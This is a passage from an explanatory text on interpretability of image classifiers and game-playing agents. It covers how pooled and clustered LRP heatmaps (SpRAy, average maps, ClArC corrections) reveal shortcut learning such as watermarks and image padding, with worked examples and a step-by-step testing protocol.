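In photographs without aeroplanes, plain borders in a suitable colour also raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The choice of padding mattered more for landscape-format pictures, which have borders at the top and bottom, than for portrait-format pictures, which have them at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest this is because a camera pointed at the sky usually leaves out rooftops and other objects near the ground, so plain areas at the top and bottom of a picture often go with aeroplanes.

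The large drop with random noise is hard to interpret, because noisy borders look like nothing in the training photographs and that alone could disturb the network. Comparing sky-blue borders with plain borders in other colours is fairer. That comparison and the higher scores for pictures that show no aeroplane are good evidence that the network used the padding, although the aeroplanes themselves mattered more. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera watching an empty sky might set off false alarms, but they didn't test this.

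### Why SpRAy clusters the heatmaps and not the images

Clustering the images would group pictures that look alike, even if the model treats them differently. For example, if we link the two-pixel network's five images, instead of their maps, when they are less than 0.5 apart, A is linked to B, and C, D and E are linked to one another. The eigenvalues are again 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are still two clear groups. But C is now in the wrong group, because the network computes C's score in the same way as A's, even though C looks more like D.

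When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs themselves, they likewise found a single connected group, arranged by colour and composition. The tag covers too few pixels to affect the overall similarity of two photographs, but it stood out in the heatmaps because it received most of the relevance.

The aeroplane photographs formed clusters, with planes in a blue sky in one group and planes on the ground in another. These groups depend only on the photographs, so they would be the same for any model. Some of the network's heatmaps also formed a cluster of planes in a blue sky, but these heatmaps also had relevance on the padding in common.

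### Average maps and the share outside the object

A simpler way to pool heatmaps is to average all those of a class. If the noise in the maps is independent, averaging 100 of them reduces it to a tenth, while anything in the same place in every picture remains. Bach and colleagues averaged random samples of 47 to 177 maps. The Fisher vector classifier's average map for horses had a hot spot in the bottom left corner, where the tag usually is. Its average map for boats had most of its relevance in the lower part, where the water usually is, while the network's relevance for boats was near the centre.

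Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested both models on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The network's map still showed evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier's map showed strong evidence against "boat", and the classifier chose "aeroplane". This is only one picture, but the mistake is the kind one would expect from the average map.

Averaging can also hide a difference between groups. Clustering separates the five maps from the two-pixel network into two groups, while averaging all five gives (0.34, 1.6), which doesn't match any of them.

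Bach and colleagues also measured how much a model uses the surroundings of an object. PASCAL VOC includes a box that someone has drawn around each object, so they could calculate:

outside-inside ratio = average relevance of the pixels outside the box / average relevance of the pixels inside the box

If the average is 0.2 outside and 0.8 inside, the ratio is 0.25. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version that counts only pixels with positive relevance and averages the ratio over all images of a class. The Fisher vector classifier had high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which fits its use of water and sky. The network's ratios were lower for most classes, but fairly high for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together.

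The boxes are only approximate. A box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane. The network's ratio for aeroplanes was also among the lowest of all 20 classes, even though the network used the padding. This strategy mattered for only some aeroplane pictures, so the class average did not reveal it, but clustering did.

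Medical researchers also use average maps. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect the disease in brain scans. Skull-stripping, a common preparation step in which a program removes everything except the brain, raised the networks' average accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. The researchers then reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes most of the texture inside the brain. Accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%, and the average LRP maps looked much the same.

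Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on the shape of the brain, particularly the contour that skull-stripping creates, and they call this a shortcut. The black-and-white scans are good evidence that the networks needed little texture. It is less certain that the contour is a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the contour may show real signs of the disease.

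### Relevance over time in Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks that learn to play Atari games from the screen and the score. In *Video Pinball*, the heatmaps showed no importance for the flippers, and the network indeed scored by nudging the table without using them.

SpRAy was run on recordings of about 95 seconds of play in each of two games. The screen images fell into many small groups, mostly of moments close together in time. The heatmaps formed only two or three main groups per game, which matched phases of play. In *Breakout*, for example, one group came from the early game and another from the final stage.

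*Breakout* is a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and knocks out many bricks without further help. To find out when a network learns this, Lapuschkin and colleagues saved it at 200 points during training and repeated the training six times. They computed heatmaps for the same recorded game situations with every saved version, and measured the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

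relative relevance = (relevance on the object / relevance on the whole screen) × (area of the screen / area of the object)

An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 5% of the relevance has a score of 5. The ball's relevance rose first, and the paddle's followed a few training stages later. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after roughly 40 to 50 of the 200 stages and levelled off around stage 80. In a smaller network, which never played as well as people do, the tunnel did not become important.

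Plain gradient maps of the same networks did not show this development. Their values were highest around the ball instead of on it, and were 0 in the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider this difference an advantage of LRP. However, a gradient of 0 doesn't mean that the network ignores the tunnel.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their LRP maps with α = 1 and β = 0. Sixt and colleagues found that maps made with this rule hardly reflect a network's upper layers, so the tunnel's rising relevance may reflect what the lower layers detect more than how the upper layers choose a move.

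Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the change as the network developing a strategy. Atrey and colleagues tested a similar claim by editing the game itself. Their *Breakout* heatmaps highlighted the tunnel prominently, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored them, in one version together with the ball and paddle. The highlight did not reliably follow the tunnel. It grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, so it depended on the tunnel's position as well as on the tunnel itself.

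The later work used a different network and didn't test LRP, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. But Lapuschkin and colleagues measured tunnels only in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall, so their curves can't separate the importance of a tunnel from the importance of those positions. Repeating the LRP measurement with tunnels in the middle of the wall would separate the two.

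## What pooled heatmaps add and what they cannot repair

Averaging heatmaps removes much of their noise, but it can't remove an error that every heatmap shares.

### Noise shrinks, shared bias stays

Take one region of the picture, such as the bottom left corner, and write its score in the heatmap of image i as:

score in map i = true contribution + shared bias + noiseᵢ

Averaging a region's score over many heatmaps reduces noise but not bias. The bias is whatever the attribution method adds to the region in every map, for example because the region is bright or has sharp edges. The noise differs between maps and averages zero. If it is independent from map to map and has a standard deviation of 1, averaging n maps reduces that standard deviation to 1/√n. With 400 maps it falls to 0.05, but a bias of 1 is still 1. A region that contributes nothing to the model's output would then have an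 average score of about 1 with a very small margin of error, which would look like a firm finding.

The LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 has a bias of this kind on the two-pixel network, where it wrongly ranks x1 first near the image (2, 1). Averaging the maps of 400 similar images still gives about (1.33, 0.67).

Pooling also guards against hand-picked examples, but it requires choosing settings such as the network layer and the number of clusters, and people can also choose these based on the results they produce.

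Subtracting the average map of a second model can remove a shared bias:

average for model A − average for model B = difference in contribution + difference in bias + noise

If both models have the same bias, it cancels when they are compared. With 400 maps per model, the remaining noise is about 0.07, so a true difference of 0.2 would be detectable, even though nobody could see it by comparing one map from each model.

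The subtraction helps only if the method responds to what distinguishes the models. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives x1 the same share of the relevance, x1 / (x1 + x2), in both the two-pixel network and the variant with h2 = ReLU(x2). Comparing these shares over thousands of images would therefore reveal no difference between the two networks.

### A watermark in every pool

The cat and dog networks of Clark and colleagues are a good test of pooling because the watermark was a shortcut for some, uninformative for others and absent from the training of the rest. For one network of each kind, the researchers pooled the heatmaps of 1,440 watermarked test pictures, subtracted the average map and computed the first singular vector, the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining differences between the maps. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for all five attribution methods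 and all three kinds of training. It was also visible when they applied the same analysis to the output of an edge detector and to the pictures themselves.

Subtracting the average removes any score that is identical in every map. The watermark's shape remained, so the scores there must vary from picture to picture. One likely reason is that a translucent logo brightens a dark background more than a pale one.

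A bias that depends on the picture can also create clusters. Adding the watermark raised the importance of the marked area even in the networks for which it was uninformative. If half the pictures of a class carry the watermark, this effect alone could split their maps into two groups, and SpRAy could produce a watermark cluster for a network that had learned no shortcut. This is an inference, because Clark and colleagues didn't cluster their maps. A simple precaution is to also cluster edge maps of the same pictures. If the same group appears among the edge maps, the cluster is poor evidence about the network.

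Pooling revealed the effect of training. Under the epsilon rule, the gap in scores between the networks with the shortcut and those for which the watermark was uninformative is too small to diagnose a network from one map, but over 720 cat pictures with the watermark, it is about 16 times its standard error. That certainty applies only to the networks in the study. Clark and colleagues averaged each picture's score over five networks before testing, so the standard error reflects variation among pictures and doesn't show how much the result would differ with another five networks.

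The choice of control model can reverse the conclusion. Maps from the networks that had never seen the watermark highlighted it most, so an auditor who used those networks as the control would conclude that the shortcut networks relied on it less than normal. The right control is a network that has seen the watermark equally often in both classes. Training one requires someone to suspect the watermark already, so this kind of comparison can confirm suspected shortcuts but can't find new ones.

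### Shortcuts that leave no cluster

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it can find a shortcut only if the shortcut appears in roughly the same place across images. Suppose a logo fills one cell of a 20 × 20 grid and receives all the relevance, which totals 1. Maps with the logo in the same cell are identical and cluster perfectly, but any two maps with it in different cells are √2 apart, as far apart as two maps that highlight unrelated things in different cells. Averaging the maps doesn't help either, because if the logo appears equally often in every cell, each of the 400 cells gets only 1/400 of the relevance. Clark and colleagues could still measure the importance of a moving watermark, but only because they knew where it was in each picture.

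Shrinking the maps makes small shifts matter less, but it also merges a small mark with its surroundings. Adding up the three colour channels, as people often do before drawing a heatmap, can hide a shortcut based on colour.

Another reason rare strategies are hard to find is that SpRAy links each map to a set number of similar maps, about 7 for a class with 1,000 maps. If only five images share a strategy, each of their maps can link to the other four, but its remaining three links must go to maps of images that don't share the strategy. The five maps therefore can't form a separate group, however similar they are.

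### SpRAy on a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues class by class is practical for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automate this step with a separability score, which is high when a class's clusters are compact and far apart. They average the score over several ways of clustering the maps, and a person then inspects the classes with the highest scores.

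The researchers first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured 20% of its images, trained a network, and then coloured every validation image to see how much the network relied on the colour. Six digits had high separability scores. For five of those, accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%, so the networks had learned the shortcut. The sixth, the digit 1, had a high score although colouring reduced its network's accuracy much less. The digit 8 had a score near zero, yet its network often labelled coloured digits as 8, so a low score does not guarantee that a class is free of shortcuts.

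The ImageNet results were similar. Anders and colleagues judged by eye whether the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones each contained a suspicious feature. The score predicted these judgements well among the top 20 classes but hardly better than chance among the others. The features they found included copies of the same rendered laptop lid, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in the class "stole", a kind of shawl.

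They also clustered relevance at hidden layers. The laptop lid and the grey border separated best at the pixels, while the clusters for "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer. At that layer, the two clusters that contributed most to the score contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, the suspicious feature, so someone who checked only the top cluster would have missed it. A person has to name what a cluster has in common and also decide whether a model ought to use it.

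Changing the layer can also change which images belong together. In the two-pixel network, LRP-0 gives the hidden units a relevance of h1 and −h2. For the five images from the clustering example, this gives:

| Image | Relevance of pixels | Relevance of hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (3, −1) |
| B | (0, 2) | (2.7, −0.7) |
| C | (0, 2) | (2.1, −0.1) |
| D | (0.9, 1) | (1.9, 0) |
| E | (0.8, 1) | (1.8, 0) |

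If we link maps less than 0.5 apart, C groups with A and B at the pixels, but with D and E at the hidden units. Both groupings make sense because C follows the same formula as A and B, but h2 hardly contributes to its score.

Once a cluster has revealed a shortcut, Anders and colleagues remove it in one of two ways. *A-ClArC* copies the feature onto images of other classes and trains the network further, so that the feature no longer points to one class. *P-ClArC* leaves the weights alone and inserts a step at one layer that holds the feature at a fixed value:

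new a = a − (a · v) × v + (z · v) × v

Here a is the list of hidden values for an image, and z is the average list for images without the feature. The direction v, which has length 1, comes from a simple classifier trained to separate images with the feature from images without it. If a = (3, 5), v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 4), the result is (1, 5). This also removes anything else useful that the network stores along v.

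Both methods worked well when Anders and colleagues tested them at hidden layers, but in those tests they simulated the shortcut by adding v itself to the hidden values. They acknowledge that the reliability of such a test depends on how well v represents the intended feature. They checked this with LRP heatmaps, so any bias in the heatmaps can affect this step too.

### Clustering by concept instead of position

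Each channel in a convolutional network responds to a pattern wherever it appears in the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a method that runs the LRP backward pass through selected channels only, producing a separate heatmap for each channel or group of channels. Adding up each channel's relevance over all positions gives a list with one number per channel. Images with the same logo in different corners then have similar lists, so clustering the lists can find a shortcut even when its position varies. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) combines concept-based explanations with prototypes, which are typical examples, to check a model's decisions.

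Channels can also reveal shortcuts that several classes share. SpRAy analyses one class at a time, but a search in the 2022 paper for all the classes that use the channels responding to a watermark found that several shared the same shortcut. Anders and colleagues also noticed that a small watermark on pictures of cartons occurs in many other ImageNet classes.

The paper then tested how much the watermark mattered for recognising safes by switching off the 20 most relevant watermark channels one after another. The channels contributed to the prediction but did not determine it, so the network must have had other evidence for a safe. This test is better evidence than the relevance scores, although a channel that responds to a watermark may also respond to other things, and switching it off removes those responses too.

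### Using clusters to repair a network

Many correction methods need shortcut labels. Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy can supply them when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. One of their tasks was to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Every picture had a watermark, which was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. There were 800 training and 200 validation images, so each group of exceptions, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, had eight training images and two validation images.

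They used five image collections, four of them in two versions, and trained a ResNet-18 on each of the nine datasets. They calculated accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of class and shortcut, then averaged the results. On artificial pictures of squares, one network was right on 97.5% of the validation images, but its four-group average on new images was 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

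SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. It did well when the shortcut was background brightness and failed completely when the shortcut was a person's gender. For the watermarked faces, it assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, and only 6 of them belonged there. About 96% of its labels over the whole dataset were right, but assuming that every smiling face has a bold watermark and every other face a faint one would have been right 98% of the time.

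SpRAy sometimes grouped images by accidental patterns other than the intended shortcut. In the tissue images, the intended shortcut was the difference in colour cast between two hospitals, but SpRAy instead grouped a few images that had a black bar across them. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their results.

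They then compared five correction methods. The table shows the average gain in group accuracy, in percentage points, over the five datasets with usable SpRAy labels.

| Method | How it corrects the network | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with many errors | 7.3 | 6.5 |
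| P-ClArC | Holds the shortcut's direction at a fixed value, then trains further | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction during training | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds generated counterexamples to the training images | 21.3 | needs no group labels |

The last method alters each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the class has really changed, and if it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data served as the teacher, in place of a human expert. The other methods had no teacher, which may explain part of this method's lead.

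Wrong labels hurt performance mainly during model selection. On the watermarked faces, RR-ClArC reached 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy labels. Yet one of the 20 leading candidates trained with SpRAy labels would have done about as well as the best one trained with true labels. Delzer and Bender missed it because they chose by validation accuracy, and some validation labels were wrong. When a group has only two validation images, a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels lowered the network's score from 72.5% to 68.8%.

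Some of these differences are probably due to chance. On one version of the squares, nearly all the SpRAy labels were correct, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. A gap of three or four points in the table is therefore weak evidence of how much label errors lower the score.

### Turning a cluster into evidence

A cluster suggests a feature to test by editing images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. A thorough test has five steps:

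- Describe the feature precisely enough to edit it, and set aside images that played no part in finding the cluster.
- Add the feature to images that lack it, and remove it from images that have it.
- Record how much the class score rises or falls, and how often the answer changes.
- Repeat the edits with a control feature of the same size, brightness and position, such as the same logo with its pieces shuffled.
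- Repeat everything on a control model that saw the feature equally often in every class during training.

For the edits that add something, the result is a difference between two differences:

effect = (change from feature − change from control feature) in the suspect model − (the same difference) in the control model

Suppose adding a logo raises the "horse" score by 3 points in the suspect model, and adding the shuffled logo raises it by 0.5. In the control model, the changes are 0.7 and 0.4. The effect is (3 − 0.5) − (0.7 − 0.4) = 2.2 points. Subtracting the shuffled logo's effect accounts for the damage that any patch would do, and subtracting the control model's result accounts for effects of the logo unrelated to the shortcut. The two models' scores can be on different scales, so it is safer to also compare how often their answers change.

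Anders and colleagues propose a similar measure, the average size of the change in output when the feature is added. It leaves out the direction of the change, so a feature that counts towards a class and a patch that merely disrupts the network can have the same value.

The ImageNet results from Anders and colleagues show why the test is necessary. SpRAy isolated a cluster of garbage truck images with a watermark, which the heatmaps strongly highlighted. But when they added the watermark to every validation image, accuracy hardly changed. Adding a jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse, and A-ClArC brought it back to about 50%. The garbage truck result doesn't fully rule out an effect from the watermark, which could raise the "garbage truck" score of every picture without making it the highest score. Recording the scores would show whether this happens.

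Corrections need controls too. Further training alone can change a network, so Anders and colleagues also trained a copy for the same time on unmodified images. As a control for P-ClArC on coloured digits, they replaced v with a random direction. Accuracy dropped far below that of the uncorrected network, so the benefit of P-ClArC depended on finding a meaningful direction.

Adding a feature to an image is usually easier than removing one. An opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels underneath, so any replacement is a guess. Edits can also separate features that always occur together. In one of the "stole" clusters, every photograph had rounded corners and showed the same person in the same blue stole. Applying P-ClArC at one layer reduced the relevance of the corners, while applying it at a deeper layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole. Rounding the corners of other photographs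 would test the effect of the corners alone.
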